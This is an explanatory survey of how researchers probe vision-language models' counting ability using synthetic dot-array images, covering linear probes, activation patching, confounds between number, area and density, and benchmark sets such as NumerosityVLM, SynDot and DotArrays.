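# Counting and numerosity stimulus sets for probing how vision-language models represent object number

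## Vision-language models, number perception and probes

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text prompt and produces text. Many of these models give the wrong number when asked how many dots an image contains, even with fewer than ten dots on a plain background. Researchers study this failure with synthetic images, because the program that draws the dots also records the correct count. They compare the correct count with the model's answer and with the count they can recover from the model's activations, which are the vectors that each stage of the network passes to the next.

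Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch to count the black stones on a 19 × 19 Go board, in effect counting dots on a grid. The training images held at most 49 black stones, but the training text included counts up to 99, so the model could already produce the larger numerals. Its accuracy was 0% on boards with 50 to 99 black stones. Its wrong answers clustered at 49 and at 5 and 6, and sometimes it produced nothing.

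The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier, on the output of the model's vision stage to predict whether each point of the board holds a black stone. Like the model, the probe was trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, but its total number of positive predictions matched the true count on boards with up to 120. On a board of 75 stones, for example, the model's answer is wrong but the probe's total is correct. A similar gap appeared in Qwen3-VL-32B, a large pretrained model. On 6 × 6 boards, the model did little better than guessing when there were more than eight stones, while the probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average.

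A benchmark would score the board of 75 simply as a failure to count. The probe shows that the vision stage had registered every stone, so the error arose later. In *RepProbe*, a study of repeated actions in video, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) argue that this distinction matters in practice, because a count that a model never represents and a count that it represents but does not report need different fixes. In the Go study, the researchers added up the stones themselves, so the probe shows that the activations mark the presence of each stone, but it remains open whether any single vector inside the model represents 75. The model also may not use all the information that a probe can recover from it.

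### From image to answer

In Qwen3-VL, for example, the vision encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. The patches exchange information across the whole image, so each vector can end up carrying information about the entire picture. The model merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one image token, which therefore covers 32 × 32 pixels. Pang and colleagues drew their stones for this model at that size, with one stone per token. Dots of other sizes may span several tokens or share one.

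Shrinking an image may erase dots a few pixels wide before any of this happens. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, note that PaliGemma 2 shrinks high-resolution images to a fixed size, which loses some fine detail, whereas InternVL3 cuts them into smaller pieces.

A connector then maps the encoder's output into the language model's input space. In Qwen3.5-27B, it produces 169 image tokens per view of a scene, each a vector of 5,120 numbers, according to *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026).

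The image tokens then enter the language model in one sequence with the tokens of the question. Each language layer updates the vector at every position, drawing only on that position and earlier ones. The image usually comes first. As Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, point out, the image tokens therefore pass through the language layers with no information about the question, and whatever they hold about number is there whether or not anyone asks for a count. The last prompt token, at the other end of the sequence, can draw on both image and question. From its vector in the final layer, the output layer computes a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary. If the prompt demands a bare number, the highest-scoring entry is normally the count, or its first digit. (Models differ in whether they write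 "42" as one token or two, which is why Alghisi and colleagues stop at nine objects.)

Anyone with the model's weights can read activations at all of these points. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reads them at the initial patch vectors, inside every encoder block, at each connector layer and at each language layer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* compares probes for per-colour counts just before and just after the connector of Qwen3.5-27B. The probes were exactly right 61.7% of the time before the connector and 65.0% after it, so the connector evidently did not discard the information.

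Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of closed models, and this skews the probing evidence because the models that count best are closed. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on counting black discs and estimated the largest number up to which each gave the exact count at least 80% of the time. That number was 6 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 7 for Qwen3-VL-32B, the two open-weight models, compared with 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some closed models did no better than Qwen, including Grok 4.20, which reached 3.

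### Numerosity and Weber's law

Numerosity is the number of objects in a display, considered as a visual property like colour or brightness. Adults can tell how many objects there are at a glance, almost without error, when there are no more than about four. Psychologists call this ability subitizing.

Beyond four, a person can count. This is a learned procedure, exact but slow, and children support it by pointing at each item in turn. A person who has no time to count has to estimate, and the estimates scatter around the true number. Weber's law describes the scatter: it grows in proportion to the number itself. If $\sigma(n)$ is the standard deviation of the estimates for $n$ objects, then

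$$\sigma(n) = w\,n,$$

where the constant $w$ is the Weber fraction. Suppose, for illustration, that $w$ is 0.15. Estimates of 10 dots then have a standard deviation of 1.5, and estimates of 40 dots one of 6. Telling 10 dots from 12 is as hard as telling 40 from 48, because the ratio is the same.

Psychologists often treat subitizing and estimation as two separate systems, but *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cheyette and Piantadosi in which both follow from a single mechanism with a limited capacity for processing information.

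### Measures of error

Exact accuracy is the share of images for which the stated count $\hat{y}$ equals the true count $y$. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two over $N$ images:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|.$$

If a model answers 4, 8 and 6 for images with 4, 7 and 9 dots, its accuracy is one third and its mean absolute error is (0 + 1 + 3)/3, or about 1.33.

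Reporting both accuracy and mean absolute error helps show how often a model miscounts and by how much. Che and colleagues tested three models on white canvases with one to ten black dots. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 76.12% accuracy with a mean absolute error of 0.25. Dividing that error by the share of wrong answers gives an average miss of about one dot. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, reached 24.07% accuracy with a mean absolute error of 4.46, so its wrong answers were off by nearly six dots on average. Scoring conventions can change the mean absolute error considerably. For instance, Khoshnoodi and Bargal score a reply without a number as zero and cap predictions at 40 so that a few extreme answers do not dominate the mean.

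Che and colleagues call the models' behaviour human-like, precise for small sets and noisy for larger ones, but results from Fu and colleagues suggest that the resemblance is only rough. Their images held between 1 and 100 objects, and the models chose among twelve possible answers, which increased by a roughly constant ratio above four. An estimator that obeyed Weber's law should be about equally accurate at each step of such a scale, but the average accuracy of the four strongest models fell from 94.94% for one to four objects to 85.56% between 5 and 20 and 52.15% between 20 and 100. Above 50, these models consistently answered too low.

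### How a linear probe works

To train a linear probe, researchers run images through the vision-language model with its weights frozen and store one activation vector $h$ per image, taken at a chosen layer and position. They then fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ comes close to the true count. Alternatively, they treat each count as a category, fit one weight vector per count, and take the count with the highest score. Whether the probe recovers the count can depend on this choice. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, used images of one to nine plain shapes and found that the single-number probe could not recover the count reliably, while the per-category probe scored above 80% on F1, which combines precision and recall.

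The probe is tested on images it was not trained on. El-Shangiti and colleagues made 1,170 images for each of their synthetic sets, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest. Alghisi and colleagues split their images into three parts, trained on two, tested on the third, and rotated the parts. A probe's score would mean very little without separate test images. The 169 image tokens of Qwen3.5-27B amount to 865,280 numbers per view, and with that many dimensions a linear rule can usually separate a few hundred images by any labels, even random ones. This is also a reason to probe one token, or the average of the image tokens, instead of all the tokens together.

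Researchers can also train probes on the same activations to predict either the true count (a ground-truth probe) or the count the model outputs, errors included (an output probe).

A large network trained on activations might work out the count by itself. A linear probe has little capacity to do so, so its success suggests that the activations already hold the count in a fairly explicit form. The model's output layer is also essentially linear, so the two can reasonably be compared at the last layer. Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared a linear probe with the model's own answer, both computed from the same final-layer vector, and the probe recovered the number of repetitions in a video clip substantially more accurately. However, the probe had the advantage of being trained on this one task.

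Both high and low probe scores can mislead. Che and colleagues object that, on very simple images, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed the input. For example, if every dot covers 100 dark pixels, dividing the number of dark pixels by 100 gives the count, and this is a linear operation on the raw image. A low score may mean only that the probe had too few training examples. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* cautions that weak results from probes trained on 80 objects cannot show that count information is absent, since probes with more training data did recover it.

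### Activation patching

Unlike fitting a probe, activation patching changes the model's computation. Researchers copy activations from one run into another and check whether the answer changes. Che and colleagues pair an image of three dots with an image of five that keeps the same layout. They save the activations from a run on the five-dot image, then run the model on the three-dot image and replace the vectors of selected tokens at one layer with the saved ones. If the answer flips from three to five, the replaced vectors carried information about number that the later layers used. The researchers repeat this for 100 pairs, layer by layer, and report how often the answer flips.

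A cruder variant overwrites activations with zeros or with an average over many inputs, which tests whether the model depends on them but not what information they carry. Hasani and colleagues tried both zeros and swaps on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They scored each swap by averaging the rise in probability of the answer it should produce and the fall in probability of the original answer, so a complete switch would score 1. Swapping the activations of the image tokens scored 0.57, and swapping those of the question scored 0.03.

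### Why researchers draw their own images

Patching of this kind needs pairs of images that differ in number and as little else as possible, and such pairs are rare among photographs. Fu and colleagues object that in photographic counting sets, number varies with the objects' size, density and appearance. Objects also hide one another, and annotators make mistakes or write ambiguous questions.

PixMo-Count, a set of 38,000 photographs labelled with automatic object detectors, is unbalanced. Alghisi and colleagues report that about two thirds of its questions concern people and that the answer "3" is more frequent than "8" in its training images. A model can gain points on such data by learning which answers are common.

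Drawing the images with a program avoids most of these problems. Alghisi and colleagues add shapes to a black grid one at a time, so that every image with several objects differs from another image in the set by exactly one object. They then redraw the same positions with 24 combinations of shape and colour. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, examine the shape and colour of objects and the colour and texture of the background. A change in accuracy between two such sets has few possible causes.

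Plain dot images are unusual inputs for these models, however. Che and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B was correct on 88.79% of computer-generated photorealistic scenes but only 73.22% of the simpler dot images, so a failure on dots may not carry over to photographs. Controlling how the dots are drawn also doesn't isolate number by itself, because each extra dot of a fixed size adds to the total area. Designers must decide which visual quantities to hold constant and which to let rise with the count.

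## How number covaries with area, size and density

Suppose a program draws $n$ identical dots of radius $r_d$ at random positions inside an invisible circle of radius $r_f$. These three numbers determine most of the visual quantities a researcher might want to control. The individual area (IA) is $\pi r_d^2$, and the total area (TA) is $n$ times that. The field area (FA) is the area of the invisible circle, $\pi r_f^2$. Sparsity is the field area per dot, and density is the inverse, the number of dots per unit of field area. The total contour, which psychologists usually call total perimeter, is the summed circumference of the dots, $2\pi r_d n$.

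Field area serves as a stand-in for the convex hull, which depends on where the dots land. In *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments*, DeWind and Brannon (2016) generated 10,000 arrays and found a correlation of 0.93 between field area and convex hull. The remaining difference matters because it depends on number. Ten scattered dots leave more of the circle's rim empty than forty do, so the hull tends to grow with number even when the field area stays the same.

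The word "density" is also used in different ways. Park, in *Flawed stimulus design in additive-area heuristic studies*, uses it for the convex hull divided by the number of dots, which is sparsity. Others use it for the total area divided by the convex hull. This is the share of the field that the dots cover, which DeWind calls "coverage".

### Why number cannot change alone

Two identities bind these quantities together:

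$$\text{TA} = n \times \text{IA}, \qquad \text{FA} = n \times \text{Sparsity}.$$

The ratio of total area to individual area is twice as large in an array of 16 dots as in an array of 8, and so is the ratio of field area to sparsity. At least one quantity in each ratio must therefore differ between the arrays. DeWind (2014), in *The Neural Basis of the Number Sense*, describes two ways to draw the 16 dots. One keeps the total area and field area of the 8-dot array, which halves the individual area and sparsity. The other keeps the individual area and sparsity, which doubles the total area and field area. Many arrays fall between these two, but no array of 16 dots differs from the 8-dot array in number alone. The same holds for apples or butterflies, if individual area means the average area of the objects.

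Any two of number, total area and individual area determine the third, which is a problem both for drawing the stimuli and for analysing the results. As DeWind and Brannon point out, a regression that uses the logarithms of all three as predictors has no unique solution.

### Number, Size and Spacing

Logarithms turn the two identities into sums:

$$\log n = \log \text{TA} - \log \text{IA} = \log \text{FA} - \log \text{Sparsity}.$$

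DeWind built a stimulus space on this, which DeWind, Adams, Platt and Brannon published as a journal article in 2015. Picture a graph with log individual area on the horizontal axis and log total area on the vertical axis. All arrays of 8 dots lie on one diagonal line, and all arrays of 16 dots lie on a parallel line above it. Moving along a line makes the dots larger or smaller without changing their number, and moving at right angles to the lines changes the number. DeWind names the position along the line Size, and the corresponding position on a graph of sparsity and field area Spacing:

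$$\log \text{Size} = \log \text{TA} + \log \text{IA}, \qquad \log \text{Spacing} = \log \text{FA} + \log \text{Sparsity}.$$

Adding the equation for log Size to $\log n = \log \text{TA} - \log \text{IA}$ cancels individual area, and subtracting one from the other cancels total area. This leaves

$$\log \text{TA} = \tfrac12 \log \text{Size} + \tfrac12 \log n, \qquad \log \text{IA} = \tfrac12 \log \text{Size} - \tfrac12 \log n.$$

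The same two steps give field area and sparsity in terms of Spacing:

$$\log \text{FA} = \tfrac12 \log \text{Spacing} + \tfrac12 \log n, \qquad \log \text{Sparsity} = \tfrac12 \log \text{Spacing} - \tfrac12 \log n.$$

For circles, the total contour equals $2\sqrt{\pi}\, n \sqrt{\text{IA}}$, so its logarithm is a constant plus $\tfrac34 \log n + \tfrac14 \log \text{Size}$.

The capital letters matter, because Size is not the size of a dot. It is the total area multiplied by the individual area, and when number rises at constant Size, the dots shrink. Take 10 dots of 400 square pixels each in a field of 40,000 square pixels, and then draw 40 dots with the same Size and Spacing:

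| Quantity | 10 dots | 40 dots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual area (square pixels) | 400 | 200 | halves |
| Total area (square pixels) | 4,000 | 8,000 | doubles |
| Field area (square pixels) | 40,000 | 80,000 | doubles |
| Sparsity (square pixels per dot) | 4,000 | 2,000 | halves |
| Density (dots per 1,000 square pixels) | 0.25 | 0.5 | doubles |
| Total contour (pixels) | 709 | 2,005 | × 2.83 |
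| Coverage | 10% | 10% | none |

The number of dots has quadrupled. Their total area has doubled, and the area of each dot has halved. The field's area and the density of dots within it have each doubled.

An image set in which number, Size and Spacing vary independently therefore still ties number to area. If $\sigma_n$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of log number and log Size across the set, the correlation between log number and log total area is

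$$r = \frac{\sigma_n}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_S^2}}.$$

In DeWind's set, pairs of arrays differed by up to 2:1 in number and up to 4:1 in Size, so Size had twice the spread of number on a logarithmic scale. The formula then gives a correlation of $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45. DeWind and Brannon measured 0.44 for total area and −0.44 for individual area. If number and Size have equal spreads, the correlation with number is 0.71 for total area and 0.95 for total contour. On such a set, a probe with access only to total contour could account for 90% of the variance in log number.

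Defining Size by perimeter instead of area, as total perimeter times individual perimeter, lowers that last correlation from 0.95 to 0.71 and makes total area independent of number. Park notes that it also produces a much wider range of total areas. The choice of axes is a convention, so readers should check which quantities an "orthogonal" set is orthogonal to.

### Each control leaves another cue

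Most image sets for neural networks use a simpler recipe and hold one quantity constant. The identities show what happens to the others when number rises from 10 to 40:

| Constant quantity | Individual area | Total area | Total contour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual area | same | × 4 | × 4 |
| Size | × 1/2 | × 2 | × 2.83 |
| Total area | × 1/4 | same | × 2 |
| Total contour | × 1/16 | × 1/4 | same |

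In every row, some quantity changes steadily with number. Constant total area is the most popular control, but a network could get every count right under it by measuring a single dot. If the dots always add up to 4,000 square pixels, there are ten when each dot is 400 square pixels and forty when each is 100. One of Fu and colleagues' conditions has this property, since its objects shrink as their number grows. When total contour is constant, the diameter of one dot is enough to give the count. Spacing also changes with number. Going from 10 to 40 dots makes them four times as dense if the field is constant, and makes the field four times as large if density is constant.

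Designers can weaken these links by letting the other quantities vary widely. DeWind and Brannon compared DeWind's arrays with two common protocols for testing people. In Panamath, number had a correlation of only −0.04 with total area, but −0.68 with individual area and −0.74 with sparsity. A protocol by the psychologists Gebuis and Reynvoet kept all the correlations between −0.36 and 0.38, but its total areas differed within a pair by a factor of 4.3 on average, compared with 1.3 for number. Park objects to such imbalance because the human visual system becomes more sensitive to whatever varies most during a session. This objection applies less to a frozen network that receives one image at a time.

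Low correlations between visual properties and number are not enough to separate them, however. In *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012) arranged their arrays so that no single visual property was informative about number, and people's estimates still shifted with the visual properties. A more basic problem is that a probe could recover number from total area and individual area together. Even if each has a low correlation with number, the difference between their logarithms is exactly log number.

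Controlling two features at a time can also accidentally correlate number with a covariate. Park re-examined a stimulus set that the psychologists Yousif and Keil had made for a study of area perception, manipulating total area and a measure equivalent to total contour. Across the pairs, the difference in number correlated at −0.81 with the difference in total area and at 0.92 with the difference in contour. Park argues that these correlations could produce the study's main result even in people who perceive area without bias.

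### People and deep networks on the same arrays

Psychologists call a pair of arrays congruent for a covariate if the array with more dots also has more of the covariate, and incongruent if it has less. Holding individual dot area constant makes every pair congruent for total area, while holding total area constant makes every pair incongruent for individual dot area. A whole image set is likewise congruent for a covariate that rises with number and incongruent for one that falls.

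*Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2019) is an early study that tested neural networks on this stimulus space. The researchers crossed 13 levels of number, from 7 to 28, with 13 levels of Size and 13 of Spacing, each spanning a factor of four, and drew ten images for every combination. Forty students saw 300 pairs of these images for a quarter of a second each and judged which image in each pair had more dots.

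The 144 networks were deep belief networks, a small and now dated design with two hidden layers. They first learned to reproduce images of dots, with no information about number. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the hidden activations for two images to pick the one with more dots, which is in effect a linear probe for relative number.

To find out what the choices depended on, Testolin and colleagues fitted a regression to each student and each network. The probability of choosing the right-hand image is

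$$p = \tfrac12 + (1-\gamma)\left[\Phi(z) - \tfrac12\right],$$

$$z = \beta_{\text{side}} + \beta_{\text{num}} \log_2 r_{\text{num}} + \beta_{\text{size}} \log_2 r_{\text{size}} + \beta_{\text{spacing}} \log_2 r_{\text{spacing}}.$$

Each $r$ is the ratio between the right-hand and left-hand images, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\beta_{\text{side}}$ captures a preference for one side, and $\gamma$, set to 0.01, allows for occasional random responses. Someone who relied on number alone would have zero coefficients for Size and Spacing. Relying on total area would make the number and Size coefficients equal, and relying on total contour would make the number coefficient three times the Size coefficient. The coefficients form a vector, and the angle between it and a quantity's axis measures how well that quantity describes the choices. The total area axis lies 45° from the number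 axis, but the total contour axis lies only 18.4° from it.

The students chose correctly on 83% of trials. Number had by far the strongest effect (t = 23.54), Spacing had a weaker one (t = 7.21), and the average effect of Size was not distinguishable from zero (t = 1.37). Individually, though, only 5 of the 40 showed no bias from either. The networks changed with training:

| | Angle to number | Angle to total contour |
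|---|---|---|
| Students | 10.79° | 18.39° |
| Networks after one pass through the training images | 15.61° | 11.69° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.49° | 15.96° |

The number coefficient also gives a Weber fraction, $w = 1/(\sqrt2\,\beta_{\text{num}})$. The Weber fraction fell from 0.32 to 0.22 between the two stages, as the coefficient rose from about 2.2 to 3.2.

The row for one pass is the important one for probing. Although the researchers trained the classifier on correct labels for number, total contour described its choices better than number did. They trained it the same way at both stages, so the later improvement must have come from the hidden layers.

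Evidence about those hidden layers is less clear. For pairs of images, Testolin and colleagues correlated the difference in the best-performing network design's activations with the difference in each quantity. After one pass, convex hull had the highest rank correlation (0.69, against 0.51 for number). After 200 passes, number and total contour were tied at 0.33. The journal version, *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2020), adds a regression on the same differences. Number had a far larger coefficient than Size or Spacing at both stages. A network that encoded total contour would also tend to show a larger coefficient for number than for Size, so this result doesn't establish whether the network encodes number or total contour.

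Regressions of this kind need independent axes, as Park shows with data from adults who judged which array had more total area. The coefficient for number was 1.06 when the other predictor was Size, −0.34 when the other predictor was total area and −3.13 when it was total contour, although the three models describe practically the same choices. A researcher who looked only at the number coefficient could therefore report that number attracts area judgments, slightly repels them or strongly repels them.

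The same method works on activity inside a brain or a network. DeWind applied it to single neurons in the intraparietal sulcus of monkeys, an area that many researchers associate with number. Some neurons encoded number, but others encoded a range of other visual features in equal proportion, so finding a number signal there does not show that the area is specialised for number.

### Constant-area and constant-contour sets for later networks

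For *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023) drew several sets of images with one to seven white circles on black. In one set, every circle had a radius of 20 pixels, so seven circles had seven times the white area of one. A second set held the total area constant. A third held the total circumference constant, so seven circles had one seventh of the white area of one. They also made versions of the second and third sets with outlines instead of filled circles, and a set with mixed radii. They trained four kinds of network on each set, from random starting weights, to label one or two circles "few" and six or seven "many".

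The two best networks were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer that merges neighbouring patches in stages. When tested on new images from the same set they were trained on, both mislabelled fewer than 1% of images in all three filled sets with constant quantities. They did worst on outlined circles with constant total circumference, mislabelling 9.3% and 6.8% respectively. This may be because the number of white pixels in an outline drawing depends on the length of the outline, so keeping total circumference constant removes overall brightness as a cue along with contour. The number of circles can still be inferred from a circle's diameter.

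The networks did much worse when the control changed between training and test. Networks trained at constant circumference often reversed their answers on other sets, labelling small numbers "many" and large numbers "few". Kajić and Nematzadeh conjecture that the networks had learned to use total white area, which falls as number rises in the training images. In other cases a network gave every image the same label. Training on five of the six sets improved results on the sixth, especially for ResNet-50 and Swin, although outlines with constant circumference remained too hard.

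In *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to classify photographs and then measured how similar its activations were for images with one to nine items. They used circles of equal total area, circles of equal total circumference, and then increasingly varied sets in which shapes and areas differed. As in human number comparison, the activations for two images became less similar as the ratio between their numbers of items grew.

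The equal-area set can't show that the ratio effect comes from number. Both images in a pair had the same total area, so each of nine circles was one ninth the size of a single circle, and the ratio of circle sizes was always the inverse of the ratio of numbers. A network that encoded only circle size could produce the same curve. The sets in which total area also differs between the two images are more informative, because object size no longer determines the count. The ratio effect survived in the first of these sets but weakened when each image mixed shapes and areas, and again with clip art from the web.

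*A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* (Park, Huber and Serences, 2022) shows that a network with one layer of filters and no training can produce a signal that tracks number. The filters respond to a bright spot on a dark surround or to its edges, and their summed response at first followed total area. When the researchers divided each filter's response by the activity of its neighbours, an operation common in biological vision, the sum followed number instead, with a regression coefficient of 13.68 for Number against 1.54 for Size and 0.78 for Spacing. The network never represents a dot as a separate item, so even a signal that passes strict controls for area and density need not involve counting. Some sensitivity to Size and Spacing returned when the dots were very small and densely packed.

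### Training under one control and testing under another

A probe can score well on held-out images from the stimulus set it was trained on by using a covariate instead of number. A stronger test is to train the probe on images made under one control and test it on images made under another that reverses the covariate's correlation with number.

If every dot in a probe's training images covers 400 square pixels, the probe can learn to predict number by recovering total area, as it might from the average of the image tokens, and dividing by 400. It will then score perfectly on new images of the same kind. But if total area is held at 4,000 square pixels, it will predict 10 whether there are 10, 20 or 40 dots. If total contour length is held constant instead, starting from the same 10 dots, total area falls to 2,000 square pixels for 20 dots and 1,000 for 40, so the probe will predict 10, 5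 and 2.5. A probe that had learned number would predict 10, 20 and 40 in both cases.

Holding total area constant removes area as a cue to number, while holding total contour length constant reverses the cue, because total area then falls as number rises. The reversal is more informative, because predictions in reverse order are hard to explain unless the probe relied on area, whereas flat predictions could also mean that the new images were too unfamiliar for the probe to work at all. Researchers should therefore report the order of the predictions as well as their accuracy. If the predictions are all too low but correctly ordered, the cause is probably a change of scale, for instance because smaller dots produce weaker activations.

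The training set determines which cue the test must reverse. A probe trained at constant total area may have learned dot size, so the test needs dots that grow with number. After training at constant individual area, total contour is also a possible cue, and holding contour constant only removes it. To reverse it, each dot must shrink to less than one sixteenth of its area as the count rises from 10 to 40. This is possible if the dots start large, since dots 90 pixels wide can shrink to just under 23 pixels. To reverse density over the same range, the field's area must grow more than fourfold, so the field soon reaches the edge of the canvas. Fu and colleagues trained their probes on dots of constant size, where total area and contour both rise with the count.

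If a probe fails the test, the activations may still encode number. Kajić and Nematzadeh trained a Swin network on constant-area images, then plotted its activations for images of constant-size circles. The images formed clusters in numerical order, yet the network labelled them poorly, possibly because its classifier relied on other directions in the activations. A fairer way to check for such a signal is to train a new probe on congruent and incongruent images together and test it under a control not used in training.

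Even if a linear probe follows number under every control in the table, the result is ambiguous. Log number equals log total area minus log individual area, so if a layer represented both areas on a logarithmic scale, the probe could subtract one from the other even if the network never did.

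## Dot arrays

In 2026, three research groups released synthetic image sets for testing how vision-language models count. The sets differ in which visual quantities they control, how large the objects are and whether the model picks its answer from a list. These choices greatly affect scores. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 84% of the time on one set, which has up to 100 objects per image, but only 10% of the time on another set's images of 21 to 30 dots.

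### NumerosityVLM

Fu and colleagues generated the 10,800 images of NumerosityVLM on a white canvas of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Each image shows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 non-overlapping apples, butterflies or human figures. There are 50 images for every combination of category, number and condition.

Three of the six conditions control size and spacing. In the baseline, every object measures 50 × 50 pixels and lies at a random position. The size-incongruent condition holds the total area at 250,000 square pixels, so the objects shrink as their number grows. The space-incongruent condition keeps the baseline's object size but holds the perimeter of the convex hull roughly constant, so larger sets are more crowded.

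The other three conditions reuse the baseline's positions and sizes and remove one visual cue after another. Single-colour silhouettes replace the detailed objects, coloured dots replace the silhouettes, and grey dots replace the coloured ones.

Fu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, which chose among the twelve possible numbers, so guessing would score 8.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.97%, Qwen3-VL-4B 77.73%, InternVL3-8B 77.21% and LLaVA-OneVision-7B 71.28%. The other three, LLaVA-1.5-7B (27.24%), CLIP (20.39%) and InternVL3-1B (15.56%), tended to repeat a few answers regardless of the image.

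| Condition | Four stronger models | Three weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.80% | 20.19% |
| Size-incongruent (total area constant) | 79.09% | 32.20% |
| Space-incongruent (hull perimeter constant) | 77.72% | 20.87% |
| Silhouettes | 72.05% | 18.17% |
| Coloured dots | 77.71% | 17.18% |
| Grey dots | 80.92% | 17.83% |

Holding total area constant raised accuracy by 1.3 points in the stronger models and 12.0 points in the weaker ones, and both gains are statistically significant. If total area helps models count, removing that cue should have lowered accuracy. Accuracy probably rose because the condition also makes the objects bigger. When $n$ objects share 250,000 square pixels, each is about $500/\sqrt{n}$ pixels wide. A single object is 500 pixels wide, eleven objects are 151 pixels each, and 74 are 58 pixels each. The objects shrink to the baseline's 50 pixels only when there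 are 100 of them. If size explains the gain, the two conditions should give the same accuracy at 100 objects.

Holding the hull's perimeter constant made no significant difference to either group. Each model was tested on 1,800 images per condition, so a large effect would have been hard to miss, and the models evidently don't need the objects' spread as a cue. But the control is imperfect, because a single object has no spread to hold constant, and a triangle encloses only about 60% of the area of a circle with the same perimeter, so the hull's area can still grow over the first few objects.

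Total area is proportional to number in every condition except the size-incongruent one. The variety of objects also tends to rise with number at the low end, because each category has five visual variants and an image can show at most one variant per object.

Removing detail had mixed effects on the stronger models, which scored 5.8 points lower on silhouettes than on detailed objects but highest on grey dots. In an analysis of variance, the choice of model explained far more variance than the condition did (partial ω² was 0.325 against 0.005), which is unsurprising because the models' accuracy ranged from 16% to 84%.

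Fu and colleagues also report that all seven models underestimate arrays of more than 50 objects. The set has only two such numbers, 74 and 100, and 100 is the highest option, so every wrong answer to an image of 100 objects is too low. Only the images of 74 objects can reveal a bias, because models can err in either direction there, with 46 and 100 as the neighbouring options. The bias is probably real, because models also undercount large arrays when they can answer with any number.

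These images need some preparation before researchers can use them for probing. The dataset card for *NumerosityVLM* defines no training and test split. It lists annotation fields for count, condition and object type but not for area or convex hull, although the generating program recorded both.

### SynDot, SynPoly and SynReal

For SynDot, Che and colleagues divide a white canvas of 336 × 336 pixels into 144 square cells, each 28 pixels wide. They choose between one and ten cells at random and draw a black dot with a radius of 4 pixels at the centre of each. SynPoly uses the same canvas but has randomly coloured polygons with three to six sides and a radius of 8 pixels. Each test set has 2,000 images.

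SynReal has 180 photorealistic images of one to ten cats, dogs, birds, cars, fish or people. The researchers generated them with FLUX.1-dev at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and people checked the results. The models had to answer with a number, without multiple-choice options. The table gives the share of exact answers, followed by the share of answers within one of the true count.

| Model | SynDot | SynPoly | SynReal |
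|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.12% / 96.21% | 53.74% / 82.27% | 73.48% / 91.01% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.22% / 95.21% | 70.34% / 94.02% | 88.79% / 98.88% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.07% / 39.22% | 33.30% / 56.71% | 54.27% / 66.34% |

Che and colleagues conclude that models count better in realistic images and attribute this to the models' training data. Consistent with that conclusion, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 16 and 30 points higher on SynReal than on SynDot. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored slightly lower on SynReal, but with only 180 images the margin of error is about six points either way.

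Object size, rather than realism, may explain why models do better on generated photographs than on SynDot. A SynDot dot spans only 2.4% of the canvas, while an animal in a generated photograph is usually much larger. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* found the opposite pattern in its own synthetic images, where models made the smallest errors with plain backgrounds and single-colour objects.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's mean absolute error of 4.46 on SynDot may partly reflect replies without a usable number, which Che and colleagues score as −1. Such a reply to an image of ten dots counts as an error of 11.

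SynDot keeps each dot's area constant at about 50 square pixels, so total area, total contour and dot density on the canvas all rise in proportion to the count. SynPoly weakens this link, because a regular hexagon has twice the area of a triangle with the same radius. But it also gives each polygon its own random colour, which adds a new cue, because the number of distinct colours almost always equals the number of polygons. SynReal doesn't control any of these quantities.

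Some errors on SynDot come from too little training on such images. Che and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 8,000 SynDot and SynPoly images, with an added penalty that steered its attention towards the objects. Its accuracy on new SynDot images rose from 73.22% to 95.40%. On images of 11 to 20 dots, more than any of these training images contained, its accuracy rose from 35.00% to 48.16%.

### DotArrays

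Jia and colleagues go to higher numbers and ask for an exact integer. Their main set has 216 images of black discs, 28 pixels wide, on a white canvas of 768 × 768 pixels. It covers every number from 1 to 10, then 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60. For each number there are four images in each of three layouts:

- **Regular:** the discs lie on a nearly square lattice, each shifted by up to 15% of a cell.
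- **Random:** the discs are at least 8 pixels apart.
- **Clustered:** the discs form two to four clumps.

Another 56 images show mixed shapes and colours, red discs among an equal number of blue ones, discs that may touch, or discs only 12 pixels wide.

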